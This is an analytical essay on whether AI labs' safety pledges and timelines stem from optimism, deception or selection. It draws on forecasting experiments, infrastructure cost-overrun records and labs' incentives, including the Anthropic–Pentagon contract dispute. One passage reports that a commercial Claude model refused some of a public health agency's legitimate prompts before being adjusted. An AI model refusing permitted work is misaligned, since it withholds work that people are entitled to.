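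An incentive to finish early can lead people to predict an earlier finish, and sometimes it also leads them to finish somewhat earlier. A lab could fairly say that an ambitious date motivates its researchers. But these experiments rewarded people for finishing early, whereas a lab can gain recruits and goodwill by announcing an early date, regardless of when it finishes.

### Bidding for a job of unknown cost

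Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested whether bidders correct for the winner's curse. They ran three sessions with economics students at the University of Houston and one with local construction executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry.

In each round, the researchers drew a true cost at random between $50 and $250 and gave every bidder a private estimate that could be wrong by up to a stated amount in either direction. The lowest bidder won and earned the bid minus the true cost, while the others earned nothing. For example, with four bidders and errors of up to $12, if a bidder's estimate of $150 is the lowest, the expected cost is $157.20, so a bid below that loses money on average. In theory, a rational bidder with that estimate would bid about $162.

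Rational bidding would have earned the winners about $5 a round. Instead, student winners lost an average of 37 cents and executive winners lost $1.01. In both groups, about two-thirds of the winning bids were too low to break even on average. The executives played only 24 of these rounds, and their loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they clearly earned less than they would have by bidding rationally. They showed little sign of learning during the session.

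The researchers then added two experienced students to a group of five executives. With errors of up to $12, the average loss grew from $0.57 with four bidders to $1.98 with seven. With errors of up to $24, it grew from $2.77 to $3.22. The executives raised their bids slightly in response to the extra competition, as they should have, but not by enough.

In 11 seven-bidder rounds, the researchers also announced the highest cost estimate that any bidder held. In theory, this should have lowered the winning bid by $1.60, but the winning bid rose by $2.91. Dyer and colleagues attribute the rise to bidders using the extra information to avoid the errors behind the winner's curse. The sample is small, but the result suggests that publishing the most pessimistic forecast alongside the others would be an easy way to counter optimism.

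Participants in such experiments start with a small balance and can't lose much more than that, so they might be gambling deliberately, like the nearly bankrupt firms in the bidding models. To test this, Lind and Plott (1991) had participants in *The Winner's Curse* agree to work off any remaining debt by photocopying and running errands. The winner's curse largely persisted.

The researchers in these auctions gave bidders estimates that were right on average, so bidders could not invent a hopeful estimate or lie about one. The experiments therefore isolate the selection effect and people's failure to correct for it. Bidders lost money on their mistakes and still made them, so labs that lose little by naming too early a date are unlikely to do better.

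The executives nevertheless ran successful businesses. After hearing the instructions, one of them asked, "What is my overhead at this time?", a question that matters in construction but made no sense in the experiment. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, give three reasons why contractors do better outside the laboratory. The industry has ways to rescue a firm that bids too low. Experienced contractors have learned how to evaluate jobs in their own trade, so they make fewer such bids. And firms' costs differ, so the lowest bidder may be the firm with the lowest costs.

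AI developers have the first of these advantages, since they can rewrite their own promises, but they have had little chance to gain the second. Dyer and colleagues expected the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets and those with high turnover.

### Offers that nobody has to keep

In the auctions, the winner had to do the job at the price it bid. *Communication in Context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018) instead studied promises that could be broken without penalty. A sender promises a receiver a share of $10, and the receiver decides whether to play. If the receiver agrees, the sender divides the money and may hand over less than promised. If the receiver declines, the receiver gets a fallback payment. In one version of the game, senders compete to be chosen by the receiver.

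In the experiment by Casella and colleagues, competition made senders' offers more generous but did not change how much they handed over, how much receivers expected to get, or how willing receivers were to play. Receivers still inferred from a high offer that the sender would probably share fairly, but they did not take the number literally.

On average, then, the receivers weren't misled, which is close to what the cheap-talk model predicts. So a gap between promise and delivery isn't enough to show that anyone was deceived. One would also need to know what the receivers expected.

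Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Trust Me*, which tested another communication game with and without competing senders. Their theory allows for people who feel bad about lying or about deceiving others. Competition led to "inordinate amounts of lying", which receivers failed to detect, and it did not make participants better off overall.

Because the two games differ, the experiments can't show which condition makes listeners gullible. Casella and colleagues' receivers at least knew that there was $10 to divide and that any offer was a share of it. Recruits who heard about OpenAI's 20% pledge would have found it difficult to discount correctly, because the company had not explained how to calculate the figure and they didn't know what full delivery would look like.

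### Persuading oneself first

The experiments so far separate sincere error from deliberate exaggeration. But people who have to persuade others may first persuade themselves, which makes the two much harder to tell apart. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception exists because someone who believes a falsehood can tell it more convincingly.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two experiments, with 688 participants in total, that tested whether people become more overconfident when they can gain by persuading others. Participants took a demanding cognitive test, and half were told that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done better than others. Before any of these conversations, the researchers asked participants privately how well they thought they had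 done. Those who knew they would have a chance to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest, although exaggerating to the researchers would not have helped them.

Trivers also proposed that the added confidence benefits the person who has it. To test this, the researchers gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, so that some became more confident through luck alone. These participants were more persuasive in the conversations that followed.

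Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found a similar effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions. Organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, so debaters can't choose the side they already agree with. The researchers asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and rewarded accurate answers. Before the debate began, debaters' factual beliefs and attitudes had already shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they had become more confident that their side had the better case.

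These results weaken one test for telling delusion from deception, which is to compare a lab's private forecasts with its public ones. If the private forecasts are just as hopeful, that counts against deliberate lying. But competition may still have contributed to the optimism, because the need to win over recruits or officials may have shaped the private belief too. For example, internal emails might show that a chief executive fully believed a safety promise that they would have doubted if they had nothing to sell.

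The distinction still matters for deciding whom to blame and what to do. Rules that depend on what the promiser expected, such as the US definition of buying-in, will miss people who have convinced themselves that they can keep their promises. Paying for accuracy may not fully solve the problem either. The debaters' beliefs shifted even though they could earn more by answering accurately, but the sums were small.

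Better evidence would come from forecasts by people who don't have to sell the plan, or from the same person's forecasts before and after they start selling it. Both experiments show that beliefs can shift within a single session, but neither followed people long enough to show whether the shift grows when an executive repeats the same pitch for years, or fades once the project starts to run late.

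### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that measured how well professionals judged their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

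Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers weren't competing for anything, and METR paid them by the hour. They had just done the work, but that alone did not correct their mistake, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Outsiders therefore aren't always more cautious than the people doing the job.

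The slowdown measured in early 2025 is out of date. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. This probably hid some of the benefit, and METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

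The first trial is therefore better evidence about people's judgement than about current AI. That judgement matters for safety timelines because some of them depend on AI doing part of the research. OpenAI's Superalignment plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. Staff who misjudge how much such a system helps them could also misjudge when the whole programme will finish, and using the system every day might not correct the error.

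### From students to companies

The construction executives did no better than the students, which weakens the usual objection that laboratory evidence from students doesn't apply to professionals. Estate agents were also biased in an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe. The agents visited a house and received a ten-page booklet about it, with an asking price that the researchers had raised or lowered by as much as 11%. The altered price influenced the agents' valuations, though they insisted that it hadn't. An AI lab's first published date could influence its later internal estimates in the same way.

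Experience can help when people do the same kind of work repeatedly. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, recruited dealers and other visitors at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. The dealers avoided the winner's curse when bidding in their usual role, even in an abstract auction without cards. But they often fell victim to it when the researchers gave them less information than their rivals had, which is rare for dealers. By analogy, an AI developer may forecast the result of a routine model test well but be badly wrong about a new kind of research.

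A bigger difficulty is that participants in these experiments made their forecasts alone, whereas many people in a company can check or distort a forecast. Groups are not necessarily more careful. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd in which teams of engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. The experiments also don't reproduce the division within a company between the people who make estimates and the people who announce them.

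The sizes of the errors don't apply to AI labs either. Students' theses took 64% longer than predicted, but this doesn't mean a lab's four-year research timeline will overrun by 64%. Records of large projects are a better guide to how much a project of that scale might overrun.

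## Cost and schedule records from public works, defence and software

The argument that planners lie about costs rests partly on records of finished projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. For each project, it compares the inflation-adjusted final construction cost with the estimate that decision-makers had when they agreed to build.

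Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects overran by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and roads by 20.4%. The estimates did not become more accurate over the 70 years the data covered.

These estimates came from promoters seeking approval, not from contractors bidding for the work. A city that underestimated the cost of a railway was usually competing with other cities for national money, often before any contractor had named a price. Most of the overrun statistics quoted for large projects are also based on promoters' estimates.

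Flyvbjerg and colleagues inferred the motive by elimination. Because the errors were mostly in one direction and had not shrunk with experience, they rejected honest mistakes and sincere optimism as explanations. That left economic self-interest and politics, which give promoters a lasting reason to understate costs. However, they did not claim "final proof" that lying was the main cause.

Their list of possible causes left out selection, which also need not fade with experience. It lasts as long as forecasts are uncertain and governments favour projects that look cheap. Deliberate understatement can also have a motive other than winning approval. Some promoters told Wachs that they kept estimates low to save public money, because they believed contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that this wastes money overall, because a project with a falsely low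 estimate can displace a better one.

### Rail and roads

If competition for money makes forecasts more optimistic, forecasts for rail projects, which compete for grants, should be worse than those for roads, which are mostly funded by formula. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compares forecast with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. The table combines its results with the cost figures.

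| | Rail | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 44.7% | 20.4% |
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51.4% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects with "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a stated cause of error | 25% | 0% |

The rail traffic figures leave out two German projects with unusually high traffic. With those included, rail traffic was 39.5% below forecast on average.

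Road traffic forecasts were also inaccurate. Half were wrong by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. Some of the worst came from Denmark, where the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 had reduced traffic and forecasters assumed the decline would last. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. This mistake made new roads look less useful than they were, so promoters had no obvious reason to make it on purpose.

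Flyvbjerg and colleagues based the 25% figure for slanted rail forecasts partly on asking project managers to explain the errors. For the other projects, they relied on a mixture of explanations from managers and other researchers, which they could not fully separate, so some of the 25% may reflect researchers' judgments rather than managers' admissions. The figure could also be too low, because people have good reasons not to admit to slanting a forecast. Even for rail, the most common explanation was uncertainty about where passengers would travel.

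Flyvbjerg and colleagues introduced the funding explanation for the difference between rail and roads in 2002 with the words "one may speculate", and have since stated it with more confidence. There are other possible reasons. Governments that want people to switch from cars to trains may publish high passenger forecasts to show they are acting on congestion. Rail projects may also be technically harder. High-speed lines had larger overruns than conventional ones, and tunnels had larger overruns than bridges, although the samples were too small for these differences to be statistically significant.

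Competition for grants also doesn't show whether optimistic forecasts come from deception or selection. It gives promoters a reason to exaggerate, but it also makes projects with honestly over-optimistic forecasts more likely to be funded. A formula that funds roads regardless of their forecasts would weaken both effects. The stated causes are therefore better evidence of motive than the size of the errors, even though the researchers' way of gathering those causes was untidy.

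### What British planners said

Flyvbjerg and Cowi, a Danish consultancy, interviewed public officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. Besides the planner who said that planners often know the real costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote a project manager who said that most decent consultants reject obviously bad projects. But in a "grey zone", the manager said, consultants have an incentive to keep a project alive because they need to make a profit.

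A consultant can produce an optimistic estimate without writing down a number they know to be false, by choosing the most favourable of several defensible assumptions each time. They may come to believe the total. An AI lab's staff could do the same with a safety timeline by assuming every research step will work the first time.

Interviews like these are good evidence that deception happens, but they can't show how common it is. Wachs, who had earlier interviewed American planners, acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, though he suspected the abuse was "nearly universal".

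### Private money and untried technology

Private companies have also underestimated costs badly. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987 to pay for the Channel Tunnel, it told investors in its prospectus that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The share price more than tripled before the overruns emerged, about a year and a half after the sale, and then fell by two-thirds.

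Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the prospectus deceptive because it presented a best case as if it were a typical one. The World Bank had seen this so often that it coined the term "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". But the students in Buehler's thesis study also gave best estimates close to their best-case dates, even though they had nothing to sell. A best-case forecast is therefore weak evidence of a motive to deceive, unless the forecaster also had a more realistic forecast.

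The best comparison for untried technology is a study of chemical, oil and minerals plants by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) uses confidential data from 34 companies on 44 North American plants, most of them the first of their kind. The companies had estimated each plant's cost several times, from early research until the engineering was complete. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the plant's final cost, so an estimate of 100% would be exactly right.

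| Estimate | Range the industry expected | Actual average | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Second | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Third | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Fourth | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Last, with engineering complete | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The earliest estimates averaged about half the final cost, which was outside the range the industry considered normal. The estimates improved as the work went on, but even the last ones were usually too low. More than half of the plants missed their production targets in the second six months after starting up.

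Managers often blamed inflation, new regulations, bad weather or strikes. Merrow and colleagues removed the cost of these outside factors from their figures and found that the factors were not the main cause. Most of the variation in the errors came from how new the technology was, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was, all of which the companies could have known early on. RAND's earlier literature survey, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), had identified similar factors across several kinds of advanced system.

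The first-of-a-kind plants help separate delusion from deception because the same companies forecast the costs of their ordinary plants more accurately. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the incentives were similar in both cases and attribute the difference to learning. This suggests that novelty can produce large errors without any additional reason to lie. Lying is still possible, because research departments compete for their company's money, and exaggeration is harder to detect when nobody has built such a plant before. Selection could also have contributed to the errors, since companies may have dropped the plants that looked expensive.

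A plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years has, to a greater degree, all the features that RAND associated with poor estimates. The engineers at least knew what their plant was supposed to produce. A lab that took the RAND results seriously would give a much wider range of dates at the start and expect most of the error to be delay.

### The dispute over error and lies

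In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), published sixteen years after the study of 258 projects, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the study's methods and called its conclusions unfounded. They argued that overruns come mainly from scope changes and complexity, and that there was no evidence that delusion or deception caused them. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and 12 colleagues replied in the same journal with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

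One disagreement was over where to start measuring cost overruns. Suppose a government approves a railway on an estimate of 100, signs contracts for 130 and ends up paying 135. The overrun is 35% measured from the approval estimate but about 4% measured from the contracts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred to measure from the contracts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that this is right for judging contractors, but that judging whether the government was well informed requires the estimate it had when it decided.

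AI promises can also be judged against either the original or a revised version. A lab that weakens a pledge and then keeps the weaker version does well by the revised standard but badly by the original. Researchers who joined because of the original pledge would reasonably judge the lab by that.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2002, explaining that they could only use projects with reliable records. They think the true overruns are probably larger, since badly run projects tend to keep worse records and their managers have less reason to share them. They have since enlarged the dataset to 2,062 projects and report that the original results hold.

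The reply is less convincing on causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes in scope raise costs but deny that these changes are the "root cause", arguing that planners should have allowed for them. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it applies equally whether the planners fooled themselves or lied.

Flyvbjerg's own explanation for overruns has changed. In 2002 he and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause and concluded that lying was the best explanation. By 2018 they were blaming "human bias, psychological and political", and Eliasson notes that Flyvbjerg's more recent papers treat optimism as the main cause. Larger datasets had confirmed the pattern of overruns in the meantime, so the pattern alone is evidently compatible with either explanation.

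The 2018 reply also repeats the argument that honest errors would be roughly random, which overlooks selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues stress that their result is significant at p < 0.001. Chance alone would very rarely produce errors so lopsided, but the p-value does not show whether the cause was lying, optimism or selection.

The critics have not established their own explanation either. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on "methodological artifacts". Even if that is true of the construction data, it would not affect experiments such as Buehler's. Scope changes can explain why a project cost more than planned, but not why the plan allowed so little for them.

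### Sweden from 2004 to 2022

Eliasson's Swedish figures cover all 276 national road and rail projects finished between 2004 and 2022, so the results don't depend on which managers chose to release data. Measured from the government's final go-ahead, the average overrun was 4%, both overall and for road and rail separately, and the overall median was 1%.

Estimates had grown much more before that point. Among projects that entered the national plan from 2010 onwards, the average estimate had risen by almost 60% by the time they were ready for construction. These figures are adjusted for construction costs, which rose faster than general inflation, so the increase in real terms was larger.

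Cost growth was very uneven across projects. Costs rose by 20% or less in half of them and did not rise at all in about three in ten, while a minority had enormous increases. If planners had cut every estimate by a similar amount, the increases would have been more uniform. Eliasson concludes that early estimates reflect the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects have very large overruns. Planners may have made these estimates sincerely, or they may have followed what the World Bank calls the EGAP principle, which assumes that "everything goes according to plan".

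Road and rail projects in Sweden compete for places in the same national plan, so their equal overruns fit the funding explanation. But those overruns are a weak test of it, because they were measured from the final go-ahead, when the competition was already over. Measured from the last national plan before the go-ahead, rail projects overran by 15% and road projects by 9%.

Eliasson doubts that deception by the Swedish Transport Administration explains much, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. He works there as well as at a university, so he isn't neutral, but his point about the budget is reasonable. Others had more to gain. The government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail, which gives its supporters a chance to understate the cost. Once a project is in the plan, municipalities and landowners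 whose cooperation it needs can also demand expensive additions, because they know cancellation is unlikely.

Selection fits the Swedish pattern well. The government chooses projects on early, uncertain estimates and rarely cancels any, and the estimates then rise. But Eliasson has no final costs for the projects that never entered the plan, so he can't measure how much of the rise is due to selection. The rest of the literature has the same gap, and researchers also have few records of what promoters privately expected. The construction records are good evidence that early estimates are too low, and the interviews are good evidence that some planners lied, but neither shows how much of the average overrun is due to delusion, deception or selection.

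### After the contract is signed

Cost records that start from the signed contract are closer to evidence about bidders, but their results vary widely. A 2012 study by Love and co-authors found that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects cost more than the contract value. Researchers at the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, also measured mainly from the award of contracts, and found overruns in only 34% of 542 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who report both results, object that the Grattan researchers removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed projects were on budget unless they found public evidence otherwise.

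Neither figure shows that contractors bid low on purpose, because buyers often ask for extra work after signing. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis studied bids for highway paving contracts and found that bidders anticipated such changes. But the changes also disrupted the work and led to disputes, which imposed costs on contractors estimated at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. Renegotiation therefore isn't always a source of easy profit, and expecting it can raise bids as well as lower them.

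Long-term concessions look more like the lowballing model. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, World Bank, 2004) examined more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean, under which private companies ran services such as water supply and toll roads. About 30% had been renegotiated, on average a little over two years after the award. Renegotiation was much more common after competitive bidding than after direct negotiation. One would expect this if competing bidders promised too much, but they could have done so either deliberately or because of the winner's curse. Companies that negotiated directly may also have secured better terms at the outset and so had less to ask for later.

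Defence cost records rarely show whether a low bidder knowingly bid below cost. A typical American weapons programme of the 1970s cost about 20% more than planned and finished just over 10% late, but these averages include changes that the military requested. Boeing won a US Air Force contract for tanker aircraft in 2011 with a lower bid than its rival, then lost more than $7 billion on the programme. It may have knowingly accepted a loss to win a long production run, or misjudged the work. Because the contract largely fixed the price, Boeing bore most of the overrun itself.

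The German government had a similar problem with a software-based toll system for lorries. The Toll Collect consortium, which included DaimlerChrysler and Deutsche Telekom, was due to start charging tolls in January 2003, but the software was not ready and tolling began only in 2005. In the meantime, the government was losing €156 million a month in tolls and had put new road projects on hold. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the developers had been too optimistic, while German politicians and journalists called for prosecutions for deceiving the government.

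### Software announced too early

Software companies also announce release dates when no buyer has asked for one. As with computer games, an early announcement can keep customers from buying a rival's product, and it may discourage a competitor from entering the market. People in the industry call products that are announced but not delivered "vaporware".

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled a company that can name a false launch date to keep a rival out, and compared the model's predictions with records of software announcements and launches. They concluded that some companies had deliberately announced products too early, while others had simply run late. As with the railways, a missed date alone did not show which had happened, so they had to look at which companies missed their dates and what those companies stood to gain.

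A false launch date can have lasting effects even if everyone later learns that it was false. A customer who has waited a year for a late program can then buy the rival's product, but the rival has already lost a year of sales and may have left the market. Safety timelines could have a similar effect if researchers turn down other jobs, or legislators postpone a law, because a lab has said it will soon solve the problem.

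## What labs gain from safety promises in hiring, sales and regulation

If AI labs overstate their safety plans for the same reason that some software companies announce false launch dates, the promises must bring them recruits, sales or more lenient treatment from governments. These benefits wouldn't prove deception, since sincere promises can bring them too, but without them labs would have little reason to lie. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the three leading AI companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so they may do more safety research than their commercial incentives would suggest.

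### Researchers

Some prominent researchers have changed labs for safety-related reasons. Jan Leike, who had praised OpenAI as a place to do alignment research, joined Anthropic soon after resigning in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August to focus more on alignment, though he said OpenAI had supported such work. He left about six months later for another start-up.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, found from employment records that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

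These figures don't show why engineers moved, and they cover engineers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic's advantage also looks smaller in the ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost, which SignalFire put at 2.68 for Anthropic and 2.18 for OpenAI, according to OODA Loop.

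Pay is a rival explanation. Felstead cites Meta's offer of more than $200 million to an Apple researcher, and TechRepublic reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's salaries. Engineers who stayed at Anthropic anyway may have given up money for its mission, or they may have expected its shares to be worth more than Meta's offer.

By 2026, even Amodei had said he worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. A promise of computing power for safety research offers some of these things, so it could attract people who would ignore a general statement about safety.

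There is moderate evidence that a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit, but only anecdotal evidence that any particular promise does. Recruits can ask current and former staff whether a lab keeps its word, and they learn much more once they work there, but by then leaving may cost them unvested shares. Even employees may not be able to tell whether a promise is being kept, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team with the 20% of compute it was promised.

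### Business and government customers

Government buyers ask for assurances and check some of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before approving it for use.

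These checks test whether a supplier can protect secrets and whether its model works well enough for the job. They don't show that the Pentagon pays more for a developer that promises to pause if its models become too dangerous. A private company has even less reason to pay for that promise. It would suffer much of the harm if a chatbot leaked its customers' data, but only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe.

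Safety limits can also make a product less useful. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. People who study diseases reasonably need fewer restrictions than the general public, but the case shows why a buyer may see a safeguard as a defect.

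In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic could have released Claude before ChatGPT but waited, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". He also said that rivals published their own versions of Anthropic's safety framework within months. If so, having a framework soon stopped setting Anthropic apart. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, Amodei went on to contrast Anthropic's record of keeping commitments with that of other companies, which suggests that he thinks safety promises are worth advertising.

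### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer losing business over a safety limit. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

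On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave them three days to agree. They refused, and President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. It made this estimate while seeking relief in court, and an injunction suspended the measures within a month. The customers' reaction is also weak evidence of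 whether they valued the limits, since they had good reason to fear the government either way.

In August, the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks.

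On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has previously reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive.

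The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its model, so it would have struggled to detect a breach. The Pentagon still fought to remove them, which suggests that it took written terms seriously even when the supplier couldn't monitor compliance. Most safety commitments are even weaker because they aren't part of a signed contract with a customer.

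OpenAI won a Pentagon deal while making safety promises similar to Anthropic's. On the evening that Anthropic lost its contract, Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement upheld OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI also claimed that its safeguards exceeded Anthropic's (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, 2026).

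It is unclear how much these limits restricted the Pentagon. Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's limits may have added little to existing law. AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that, after criticism, Altman said OpenAI would modify the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The original wording may have been weaker than Altman had described, or OpenAI may have wanted to make a real limit clearer. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", but he runs the rival that had just lost the contract.

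The dispute also tested how strongly staff felt about such limits. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses, according to Fortune (2026). Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the signatures don't show that these employees would have left. Caitlin Kalinowski did resign from OpenAI over its deal, saying that the issues "deserved more deliberation than they got". Early reports called her the company's robotics chief, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this and noted that she was not a researcher. Her resignation is therefore weak evidence about the researchers labs compete hardest to hire.

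### Consumers

Consumers reacted more visibly. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the break with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app in Apple's app store rose 775% that Saturday.

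Part of Claude's rise had other causes. It ranked 42nd on 8 February, according to figures Anthropic gave EMARKETER for *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, and had reached the top ten by 13 February, two weeks before the break. 9to5Mac links the earlier rise to a Super Bowl advertising campaign targeting OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic said its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but that figure includes growth from the weeks before the dispute.

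The surge is still reasonable evidence that consumers sometimes reward a safety limit. But they were responding to a widely reported sacrifice, and routine safety commitments rarely get as much attention. Downloading a free app also takes little effort. The evidence that business customers reward safety limits is weak, and the Pentagon case shows that a limit can be expensive for a lab. Consumers can do little to check a lab's promises. Large business and government buyers can test the model they receive, but they can't see how the lab trains the next one.

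### Regulators

A lab can also gain if its promises persuade lawmakers to delay a law or write a milder one. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled companies that reduce pollution voluntarily to head off regulation. In their model, citizens who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it, so they campaign only if the law would improve on the companies' voluntary efforts by enough to justify the time and money.

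Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 70, the law would add only 30, just enough to cover the cost of campaigning, so citizens have no reason to campaign. The companies then do less than the law would have required. If the cost of campaigning rises to 60, the companies need to provide only 40. Voluntary efforts should therefore shrink when the threat of a law weakens. Maxwell and colleagues, who used membership of conservation groups to measure that threat, found supporting evidence in American data. Toxic emissions fell more where membership was higher.

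In this model, citizens can see what the companies have done. If they could see only the companies' promises, a company could promise 70, deliver 10 and still prevent the law until somebody measured the difference.

King and Lenox (2000) measured such a difference in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on health, safety and the environment, but the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them. King and Lenox used emissions data that factories had to report by law, and found that members improved no faster than non-members. The estimates suggest that members improved more slowly.

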